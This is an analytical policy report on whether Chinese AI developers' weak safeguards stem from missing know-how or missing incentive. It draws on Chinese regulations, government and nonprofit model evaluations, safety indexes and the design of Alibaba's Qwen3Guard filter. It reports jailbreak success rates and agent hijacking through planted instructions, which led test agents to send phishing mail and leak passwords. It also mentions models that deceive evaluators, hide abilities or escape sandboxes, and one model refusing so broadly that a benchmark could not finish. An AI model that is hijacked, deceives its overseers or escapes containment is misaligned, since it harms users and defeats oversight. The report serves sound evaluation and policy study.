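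To tell whether a company withdrew a feature because it lacked skill, an observer needs to know how much the feature earned. Suppose a rule lets Able and Keen, the skilled and unskilled companies from the earlier example, keep a feature only if its safeguards reach a level of 8, which costs Able 32 and Keen 128. If the feature earns each of them 50, Able complies and Keen withdraws, so an observer can infer that Keen lacks skill. If it earns each of them only 20, both withdraw and the observer learns nothing about skill. Without knowing what user-made companions earned for Alibaba, outsiders should treat its withdrawal as roughly neutral between a lack of know-how and a lack of incentive.

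Qwen also took down its broader agent functions, even though the rules exempt tutors and work assistants. A company that could reliably tell a companion from a tutor might have kept the tutors, so the removal may reflect a lack of skill or a lack of interest in the feature. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Testers could pose as distressed users there and see how often the app responds properly. The results would be much better evidence of ByteDance's skill than the date it removed a feature from Doubao.

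### What binds on frontier risk

Neither set of rules requires a frontier-risk evaluation. Chinese officials have said a lot about frontier risks in 2026, but most of it is guidance, which developers can ignore without a direct penalty.

| Measure | Status | What it requires on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September) | Guidance | Nothing compulsory |
| Policy on AI agents (May) | Policy with general duties | Better ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour |
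| Ethics review measures (April) | Final regulation | An ethics committee, plus outside expert review for certain high-risk projects |
| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once finished, now in drafting | Not yet settled |
| Registration of technology exports (October) | In force | A form before certain transfers abroad |
| Licences for exporting advanced models (October) | Draft | A licence, automatic for some open-source work |

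The frameworks come from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first as a "toolbox" rather than hard law, and the second as an instruction manual with more than 30 measures, such as keeping the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, also sorted risks into five levels, the highest being "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Its only countermeasure against criminals who misuse open models was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, which the Carnegie Endowment called unsatisfying.

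The third version, released on 14 September 2026, is much more specific about the dangers. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities, and break out of a test environment into outside systems to get a better score. It acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. It also makes promoting AI innovation the top priority. On catastrophic risk, its opening principles call for research into guidelines that everyone could accept. SemiAnalysis finds no duty in this version that depends on what a model can do.

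Companies helped to write the framework, alongside research institutes and bodies under the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Some people in the industry have therefore very likely heard of these risks, but the companies' involvement is only weak evidence that their engineers can measure them.

Binding rules may grow out of this work. On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group led by Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results, AI Safety in China reported. TC260's priorities for the year include agent safety, safety guardrails, human-like services and data protection, but not biological or chemical misuse. A 90-page TC260 report on agents identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards,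 mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

The mandatory standard on agents would change more. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the world's first of its kind. In the meantime, the May policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and directs developers to improve their ability to intervene. A duty to "improve" is hard to enforce, and an observer couldn't say on which day a company had broken it.

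Senior officials have also become more explicit. Wang Lihong of the CAC said on 1 September that frontier models that escape sandboxes (sealed test environments) and attack real systems require particular vigilance, The Standard reported. Nine days later, AI Safety in China covered the regulator's warnings about loss of control and about AI in biology. Such speeches may lead developers to expect greater losses later, and a careful company might start preparing. But companies hear speeches on many subjects. Colville heard during his visit that the CAC was staying fairly hands-off for the moment, and his impression was that each company was rushing to do as much as possible before the regulator stopped it.

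The ethics review measures, which ten institutions led by the industry ministry issued on 2 April, impose a firmer duty. They require companies, universities and institutes to have a committee review AI projects before they proceed. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version drops that phrase. However, a company can set up a committee quickly and can hand the reviews to an outside centre, and the standards for a competent review have not yet been issued.

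Export controls are the newest measure and in some ways the most serious. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the licences would cover the core technology of any large model that passes one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ computing operations in training, two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or a place in the world's top ten. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first, and only four had reached the second.

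The Commerce Ministry gave safety reasons for the controls. Its spokesperson cited AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself, which could threaten everyone if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired it, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But the controls would exclude technology that is already public, and the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development. Before the draft came out, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* wrote that talk of such controls might reflect worry about losing know-how as much as worry about dangerous models. The draft's details fit the worry about losing know-how fairly well. It would also control chip designs, and a model could qualify for the top ten by its training efficiency or its safety performance. Read literally, the draft could require a developer to get a licence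 because its model scored well on safety.

While the draft is pending, exporters must already register certain transfers, such as licensing a technology to a foreign company or selling control of it. They must state who will receive the technology and for what purpose, but registration doesn't require a biological-risk test, so doing it promptly would show only that a company can complete the paperwork. The draft might even speed up releases, because developers can put their weights beyond the new controls by publishing them before the final version. A burst of very large open models in late 2026 would be another quick response to a rule, but it wouldn't show that developers were taking more care.

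### What a binding frontier-risk rule would show

The CAC could create a much better test by announcing that, from a certain date, every filing for a large model must include an evaluation of whether the model helps people make biological weapons, with the method and results. It would block the launch of any model whose filing lacked one. Alibaba and ByteDance can afford the work and could hardly withdraw their main models the way they withdrew companions. If they produced sound evaluations within a few months, that would be strong evidence against the know-how explanation. The incentive explanation would be similarly weakened if they missed the deadline, sought foreign help or submitted evaluations with beginner's mistakes while their launches waited.

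The CAC would need experts to read the tests. Outsiders could also run the same refusal tests on each model before and after the deadline. CAICT added frontier risks to its own set of tests in February. These outsiders would need a good record of what companies already did without a rule. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability. An observer shouldn't credit a later rule with that sort of caution.

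A rule with a size threshold would be even more useful. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for open-weight models, with stricter treatment for riskier ones. Suppose the strict tier began at two trillion parameters and one developer released two similar models, one just above the line and one just below. The same engineers would have built both, so better safeguards on the larger one would point to incentives. If the safeguards on both were equally weak, even though the larger one faced a heavy penalty, the developer would more likely lack the skill. The developer might also keep its next model at 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid the strict tier, which would show that the rule mattered to it but not whether it could have complied.

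## Comparing safeguards across harms and across developers

China has no such rule yet, so an observer has to look for places where incentives already differ, such as between different harms within a single model. A developer has strong reasons to control what its model says about Chinese politics and weak ones to stop it from helping hackers or poisoners. Graham Webster of Stanford, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, notes that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. If the same company controls political content well but does little to prevent misuse, a general lack of skill is a less likely reason.

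An observer can also compare companies. Several Western developers could easily hire people with safety know-how, so if their safeguards are poor too, access to know-how isn't enough to produce good ones.

### DeepSeek on politics and on crime

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, measured both kinds of control when it evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

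R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

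CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The results may suggest, but don't establish, that DeepSeek tightly controls what its models say about politics and hardly restricts their help with crime.

But V3.1 matched the state's talking points in only 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. These figures aren't refusal rates, so they can't be compared with the 94 percent. A model that declined to discuss Tiananmen would probably repeat few talking points, even though it would satisfy the censor. A model might also repeat the official line because it learned from a lot of official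 text, even if nobody built a safeguard.

A model's behavior can also vary with the language of the test. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese state's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. (CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.) Moonshot may have concentrated its political control on the language its regulator reads, or the Chinese text the model was trained on may just contain more of the official line. Either way, a tester who sends biological requests only in English is using a language in which the developer has less reason to be careful. Sending the same requests in Chinese would take little extra work, and stronger refusals there would suggest that the developer lacks the incentive to protect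 the model in English rather than the know-how.

CAISI's evaluation is good evidence that DeepSeek's misuse safeguards were weak, but poor evidence that its political safeguards were strong. The better evidence for strong political safeguards is that DeepSeek's chatbot passed the CAC's test questions.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on offensive-cyber tasks and on dual-use biology tasks, where a legitimate scientist and an attacker might both want the answer. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, The Next Web reported, and it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

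CAISI got a different result with requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 30 such cyber requests, most of which GLM-5.2 refused. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept whichever worked best, but the model still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. However, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack and didn't mention a criminal purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models in the test.

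Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused 26 percent of such tasks would still refuse none in a set of ten about one time in twenty. SaferAI's result makes chance a less likely explanation.

Z.ai has evidently trained its model to refuse users who say they are criminals, and perhaps it doesn't know how to recognise criminals who hide it. But refusing self-declared criminals also loses Z.ai almost no customers, while refusing all work on software flaws would drive away the programmers and security teams who pay for that help. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because criminals change tactics in a week and hospitals can't. Whoever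 is right, Z.ai has a commercial reason to leave the model permissive.

GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking also fits the incentive explanation. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. A hijacked agent harms the customer using it, for instance by leaking his files, whereas an agent that builds a cyberattack on request harms a stranger. Z.ai protected its customers much better than strangers, as we would expect if its incentives come from the people who pay it.

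One objection is that a developer can train its model against published attacks. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new ones, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models. Resisting hijacking also takes a different skill from judging dual-use requests, since the model mainly has to keep track of whose instructions to follow. And DeepSeek didn't give its customers protection from hijacking in 2025, though they would have wanted it then too.

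Z.ai's next model doesn't seem to have closed the gap. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards, though these researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

### Whether the missing safeguards are harder to build

The comparison between harms works only if the safeguards require similar skill. Much political censorship consists of recognising known topics, and a long list of names, dates and slogans catches many of them. Deciding whether a question about growing bacteria comes from a student or from someone planning to poison people requires some biology, and the question alone often doesn't give enough information to tell.

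In the earlier model, safeguards settle at s = b/k, the benefit divided by the cost factor. Suppose a developer's political safeguards reach 8 and its biological ones only 2, a fourfold gap. If biological safeguards are twice as costly to build, cost explains a factor of 2 and weaker incentives explain the other factor of 2. An observer who ignored the difference in cost would attribute the whole fourfold gap to incentives.

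However, difficulty is a poor excuse for a refusal rate of zero, because a developer that can't tell the student from the poisoner can refuse both. Opus 4.7's behaviour in SaferAI's cyber test suggests that Anthropic accepts a good deal of refusing legitimate users. Refusing everything on a subject takes little more skill than blocking a political topic, which any Chinese company with a registered chatbot has already had to do. Z.ai presumably judged that such crude blocking wasn't worth the annoyance to customers. Skill still matters, since more precise blocking would annoy fewer customers, but a developer that cared a lot about the danger would have used the crude version in the meantime.

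A bigger problem is that the testers compared different kinds of product. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without extra filters, because that is how a user who hosts the model would run it. The American models kept their public versions' filters. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's own online service, and it warns that results there might differ, especially on safeguards. Some of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus is therefore due to the filters on Opus.

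The distinction also affects incentives. Anyone who has a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI testers. A developer might reasonably ask why it should spend months teaching a model to refuse when a stranger can undo the lesson. Its b would then be low because of how it releases its models, even if it worried about misuse as much as Anthropic does. (It did choose to release them that way, of course.)

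Political control has the same complication. Chinese regulation applies to the service, not the model, as Labenz points out in The Cognitive Revolution, so a company can leave much of its censorship to a separate monitor that cuts off conversations. Tests on downloaded weights could miss that monitor.

A fairer test would use the developer's own website for both harms. The tester would send plain and disguised requests in Chinese and English, using the same disguises for every subject. It would also help to include a harm that China polices but that takes judgement to spot, such as fraud or a user in despair. Suppose a chatbot catches most disguised requests for help with a scam but almost no equally disguised requests about pathogens. That would show that its developer can train a system to judge intent, so the difficulty of judging intent would not explain the gap. The developer might still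 lack expertise in biology, but it could hire biologists.

Until someone runs that test, the comparison between harms should count for less than it did in the earlier invented example, which used a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the incentive explanation. For real developers, 2 seems more reasonable, given the difference in difficulty and the mismatch between model weights and services.

### Western developers with low grades

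The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using published documents, benchmark results and a company survey. Five companies answered the survey, and Z.ai was the only Chinese one among them. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is 4.0 and anything below about 0.7 is an F.

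| Developer | Average score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Two Western companies, xAI and the French firm Mistral, did worse than Z.ai and Alibaba, though both could probably find people who know how to test a model. Mistral has since released its own guard model, Shieldstral, which it says matches models seven times its size. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, so its current staff may well lack the know-how. But if xAI could hire people who have it and doesn't, the company lacks incentive.

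xAI also fell from a D to an F in about half a year. Companies seldom forget how to do things that quickly, although they can lose staff, and the institute had added two indicators since the last edition. Even the leaders moved backwards in one respect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, and nobody suggests that they did so out of ignorance.

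None of this shows that Chinese companies have the know-how. xAI could have it, like Able in the earlier example, while DeepSeek lacks it, like Keen.

The grades make a lack of know-how less necessary as an explanation for the Chinese companies' low scores, because three of the six Western companies also scored below 1.5. If each of the three Chinese companies independently had the same 50% chance of scoring that low, all three would do so one time in eight. That is unusual enough to suggest that they have something else in common, but it could as easily be their regulator and customers as a shortage of skilled people.

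The last two columns of the table are more informative than the overall grade. On current harms, which include standard safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy and how companies handle incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba are just behind Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta. On risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing, Z.ai and Alibaba get an F and Google DeepMind gets a C+. The Chinese companies do tolerably well on issues that Chinese regulators care about, such as labelling AI-generated content, and very badly on those the regulators have left alone. This repeats the comparison between harms with different evidence, but the comparison is imperfect because the current-harms grade also covers military use, which counts against several American companies, and because running a trial with human volunteers is harder than adding a watermark.

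The index has other weaknesses for this purpose. It rewards publication, so it misses private tests. Some indicators measure whether a company has joined schemes, such as the European Union's code of practice, that matter more to firms selling in the West. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. The difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 is too small to be meaningful. The index doesn't cover ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot or MiniMax.

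The reviewers said that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety. If they are right, these companies do little more than the state requires. That supports the incentive explanation, though the reviewers were giving their impression, not reporting a measurement.

### Setting OpenAI and Anthropic aside

The index allows a rough check of Labenz's claim that much of the difference would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic. Its five American companies average 1.78 and its three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average drops to 1.33 and the gap to 0.59, so much of the gap does disappear, about 44 percent. Removing Google DeepMind as well leaves only Meta and xAI and shrinks the gap to about 0.25.

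Jailbreak tests show a similar pattern. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests how well models resist jailbreaks, finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to break. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are easier, and Chinese models are easier still. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks (single methods that work on almost any forbidden request) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google surely has the expertise to do better, since the index gives it the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic.

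xAI scores below Z.ai and Alibaba on the index, yet Grok is harder to jailbreak than Chinese models. The jailbreak result deserves more weight because it measures the safeguard rather than the paperwork. It also shows that a gap remains even when Chinese models are compared with those of an American company that seems to care very little about safety. Perhaps xAI gains some skill just by hiring engineers from more careful companies, which would support the know-how explanation. But Grok is also a closed model behind a service that xAI controls, which gives it safeguards that downloaded weights can't have.

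It is odd to remove the two best companies from one side and none from the other. The safety shortfall is by definition a gap between Chinese developers and the most careful Western ones, so Labenz's argument can't eliminate it. The argument does show that being American, with the access to expertise that brings, doesn't make a company careful. OpenAI and Anthropic must have something that Meta and xAI lack. If it were secret practical skill, the know-how explanation would still hold, and it would apply to Meta and xAI too. But employees often move between these companies, so the secret would be hard to keep.

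### Concordia AI's monitor

The research group Concordia AI runs the broadest comparison from the Chinese side. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitor scores each model on capability and safety, and combines the two scores into a risk index. The first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

Concordia found weak safeguards in models from many countries. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of the models refused more than 80 percent of the time, and 35 percent refused less than 20 percent of the time. Concordia also used a benchmark with 31 jailbreak methods, on which a higher score means stronger safeguards. Only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed above 80 across all the tests. That matches Labenz's view that these two companies are the outliers.

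The risk index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, while Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier on biology. Tencent is far richer than MiniMax and can recruit from the same pool of Chinese engineers, so a general Chinese shortage of know-how doesn't explain why MiniMax's trend was better. But the risk index also rises when a model gets more capable, so Hunyuan may have become more capable in biology while its safeguards stayed the same. The safety score is therefore a better measure for judging whether developers lack know-how or incentive.

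The second version of the monitor, released in July 2026, plots 47 models and adds manipulation to the dangers it covers, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab has argued since 2024 that capability and safety should rise together, along a 45-degree line. Labenz finds Chinese models visibly below that line and says people in the Chinese field don't much dispute it.

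Concordia's main finding this time was that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety on loss-of-control risks had stagnated. No Chinese rule required the improvement. Developers might have learned from published methods, or they might have wanted to avoid more headlines about jailbreaks, and the trend alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Lack of know-how is a more plausible explanation for the stagnation on loss of control, since developers know how to teach a model to refuse a request but not how to make sure that it isn't deceiving its supervisors. But Western developers lack this knowledge too. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+ for control of very advanced AI, and Meta, xAI, Mistral and all three Chinese companies got an F. A gap in knowledge that all developers share can't explain why Chinese developers do less than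 Western ones. It could explain only why their efforts fail, and an F for a company that has published no plan at all mostly reflects a lack of effort.

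## Tracking the adoption of open safety methods and guard models

A free safety method should help a company like Keen, which lacks skill, and do little for one like Able, which lacks incentive. So an observer can compare how quickly each developer adopts free safety methods with how quickly it adopts free methods that make models cheaper or more capable.

### Measuring the adoption lag

The adoption lag is the time from a method's public release to its first documented use in a developer's main model or product. The observer starts by listing open methods and their release dates, including any from Chinese universities, ideally before checking which developers use them. Otherwise the list will favor methods that have already spread, because those are mostly the ones people hear about.

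The observer then searches each developer's technical reports, model cards (short documents that accompany a released model) and product manuals, in Chinese and English. A company may rename a technique it borrows, so the observer has to search for descriptions of the technique as well as its name.

Many developers will have no first use to record, and leaving them out makes adoption look much faster than it is. Suppose eight developers could use a method. One adopts it after four months, another after six months, and the other six developers still haven't after 13 months. The two adopters average five months, but the median lag across all eight developers is more than 13 months. The right entry for the six non-adopters is "not yet after 13 months". A developer that launched its first chatbot five months ago gets "not yet after five months", because it has had only five months to adopt the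 method.

Some methods work only while a company trains a model from scratch, so the adoption lag for those should be measured from when the company begins its next new model. Technical reports tend to appear months after the engineers made their choices, which makes the measured lags too long. This reporting delay matters less when comparing two methods, since it lengthens both lags.

### How a guard model works

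Guard models suit this test because a company can put one in front of an existing chatbot without retraining anything. Alibaba's Qwen team released a family of guard models, Qwen3Guard, on 23 September 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use them for free (Qwen, 2025).

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the team built its guard models. The team collected 1.19 million examples, about 41 percent of them user requests and the rest model answers. Chinese and English together made up just under half. Language models wrote many of the requests from lists of keywords. The team also paired dangerous requests with similar harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the guard models wouldn't learn to flag the word "make". Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests seldom write harmful answers, so the team got those from base models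 without that training. Several Qwen models then voted on each example's label.

The guard labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial. To find the controversial cases, the team split its data in half, trained a strict guard and a lenient guard on one half, and ran both on the other. It marked an example as controversial if the two guards labeled it differently. A company that uses the guard can block controversial cases (strict mode) or let them through (loose mode).

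Qwen3Guard comes in two versions. The generative version reads a whole request or answer, then gives a verdict and a category of harm. But chatbots display their answers as they write them, so a user may have read most of a harmful answer before this version checks it. The streaming version judges each token (a word or piece of a word) as the main model produces it, and flags the answer when it judges two tokens in a row to be harmful.

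To train the streaming version, the team needed to know where the harm begins in each harmful answer. It cut the answer off after each token, had several models write continuations, and looked for the first point where at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. A large model then checked that the text up to that point was already harmful, not just likely to lead to harm. In about 86 percent of tests on ordinary answers, the guard's first alarm fell within the sentence that human annotators had picked.

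Both versions come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, so the smallest streaming guard adds roughly 2 percent to the computing work. The generative version is a poor substitute for the streaming one in live checking. If it rereads the whole answer so far after every 32 new tokens, as it did in one of the team's experiments, it reads 16,896 tokens to check an answer of 1,024.

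The team reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A guard that catches 90 of 100 harmful requests and raises ten false alarms scores 90. The largest generative version averages 90.0 on seven English tests of requests and 83.9 on seven tests of answers, compared with 87.0 and 79.9 for the best older guards. The smallest version averages 88.1 and 82.0, also higher than the best older guards.

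However, those averages use the better score from the strict and loose modes on each test. In either mode alone, the largest version averages about 86 on the English requests, slightly behind the older open guard PolyGuard, but still leads on answers.

Qwen3Guard's biggest lead over older guard models is on politics. On the team's own set of politically sensitive requests in Chinese, its largest version scores 88.6 in strict mode, compared with 48.3 for the best older guard. Its nine categories of harm include political sensitivity, sexual content, copyright violation and jailbreaks, but none explicitly mentions biological or chemical weapons. A plain request for a nerve agent would presumably count as "violent", a category that includes making weapons, but the categories don't specify how to treat a dual-use question about a pathogen. A developer could therefore install Qwen3Guard promptly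 to please the CAC and barely reduce its frontier risk.

### Who runs Qwen3Guard

Alibaba put its own guard model, Qwen3Guard, to commercial use without delay. Qwen's release post already advertised a paid service, AI Guardrails, "powered by Qwen3Guard technology". On Model Studio, the platform where businesses rent Qwen models, Alibaba Cloud recommends an input check based on Qwen3Guard for two of its main model series. The platform matches a check to the model when the customer's software adds a certain label to its request, so protection seems to depend partly on the customer.

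The documentation mentions pornography, politics and violence first. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Guardrails product overview* adds leaked passwords, personal data, jailbreaks and attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions. Its *AI Guardrails* page advertises one-click activation, with payment per call or per token. Alibaba thus sells its customers protection against attacks and trouble with regulators, so it had good reasons to deploy the guard at once. Because Alibaba invented the guard, its immediate deployment doesn't show how quickly the company learns from others, but it does show that Alibaba can build and run a filter.

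It is less clear which guard models, if any, the other developers use. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all said that they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards, according to Cybernews' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. They could be using Qwen3Guard, a guard of their own, or neither. ByteDance and Baidu sell their own filtering services, so they would have little need for a rival's. Developers also have many alternatives to Qwen3Guard. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents a configurable platform and compares it with Qwen3Guard, and *PGuard* (2026) compares separate guards of this kind with "native" ones that work from within the main model.

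Practically every registered Chinese chatbot must have some kind of filter, or it would not have passed the CAC's questions. Observers can therefore learn more by recording whether a developer runs *any* guard that covers biological, chemical and serious cyber misuse than by searching only for the name Qwen3Guard, which reveals little.

Download counts are a weak measure of adoption. Researchers download guards to grade experiments, not to protect customers. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical models, used Qwen3Guard as its judge. Other people publish altered copies, such as aashish1904's compressed version of the smallest model (*Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B-GGUF*), so the count is spread across many pages. Alibaba Cloud's customers can also deploy the guard directly on its platform, according to the company's *Best practices for safety guardrail risk detection*. Finally, a company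 needs to download a guard only once, even if it has 300 million users.

A company's silence about its safety filters is also ambiguous, because the company may not want to tell attackers which filter they have to beat, or it may just disclose little in general. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives Alibaba a zero for disclosing which of its products supply the user data it trains on.

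Outsiders can look for a guard without the company's help by sending the same dangerous requests to its website and to a downloaded copy of the same model. If the copy answers and the website doesn't, something on the website is probably blocking the requests. Model Studio returns the error "DataInspectionFailed" when it withholds an answer. A reply that vanishes in mid-sentence suggests a streaming guard.

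A tester might also be able to identify the guard from its mistakes. He could run Qwen3Guard on his own computer, collect a few hundred harmless requests that it flags, and send them to the website. If the website refuses most of those but answers similar requests that Qwen3Guard lets through, the site probably runs Qwen3Guard or a closely related model.

### A baseline from Muon

A 13-month lag means little unless we know how fast the same companies adopt methods they want. Muon is a useful comparison. It is an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in December 2024, after using it to set speed records for training a small model. In February 2025, researchers at Moonshot reported that their modified version needed only about half as much computation as AdamW, the standard optimiser. That July, Moonshot released Kimi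 K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a further modified version. Zhipu's GLM-4.5, released the same month, also used Muon.

| Method and release | Developer | First documented use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, December 2024 | Moonshot | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 months |
| Muon, December 2024 | Zhipu | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | 7 months |
| Qwen3Guard, September 2025 | Alibaba | AI Guardrails, September 2025 | 0 months |
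| Qwen3Guard, September 2025 | Any developer with no documented use by October 2026 | None | More than 13 months |

If a thorough search put Moonshot in the bottom row, with no comparable guard of its own, it would be hard to blame the company's slow reading of other people's work. Moonshot would have taken seven months to master a difficult training method that no one had tried at that scale, but gone 13 months without installing a filter that its engineers could probably get running within weeks.

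Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a company like Keen has a 10 percent chance each month of adopting a free guard, and a company like Able has a 2 percent chance. The probability that the company still hasn't adopted one after 13 months is 0.9¹³, or about 25 percent, for Keen and 0.98¹³, or about 77 percent, for Able. No adoption after 13 months therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of the incentive explanation, assuming outsiders would find out about any adoption. If only half of the companies that adopt a guard ever document it, the chance of finding nothing rises to 63 percent for Keen and 88 percent for Able. The ratio then falls to 1.4, which makes a lack of documented adoption quite weak evidence on its own.

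Using Muon as the baseline also makes capability methods seem to spread faster than they usually do, because Muon is known for having spread fast. A fair comparison would use a dozen capability methods from late 2024, most of which probably were not widely adopted.

Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers have done much more than read papers to acquire capabilities. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and holding 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *China AI Daily Brief* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic says they did this for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges concentrated on agents, coding and vision. DeepSeek had 150,000, which leaves more than 12 million for MiniMax.

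Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't inspect its records, so these figures warrant some caution. If they are roughly right, the companies went to considerable trouble and took some legal risk to make their models more capable. They could have collected Claude's refusals of dangerous requests through the same accounts with little extra effort. DeepSeek's exchanges reportedly touched on alignment, specifically "censorship workarounds", which sounds closer to content safety than to frontier risk. Still, the allegation covers only what the companies took from Claude, and they may have done safety work that didn't involve it.

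### Why a free method may go unused

A company that wants the benefits of a free method may still lack the knowledge to use it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, absorb it and apply it depends on what the firm already knows. Much of that prior knowledge comes from the firm's own research. Moonshot could use the Muon optimiser because it employed people who understood optimisers well enough to fix the problems that appeared in larger models. A company with no safety researchers may have nobody who could fix similar problems in a biological-misuse filter, or who would notice that a good one had been released.

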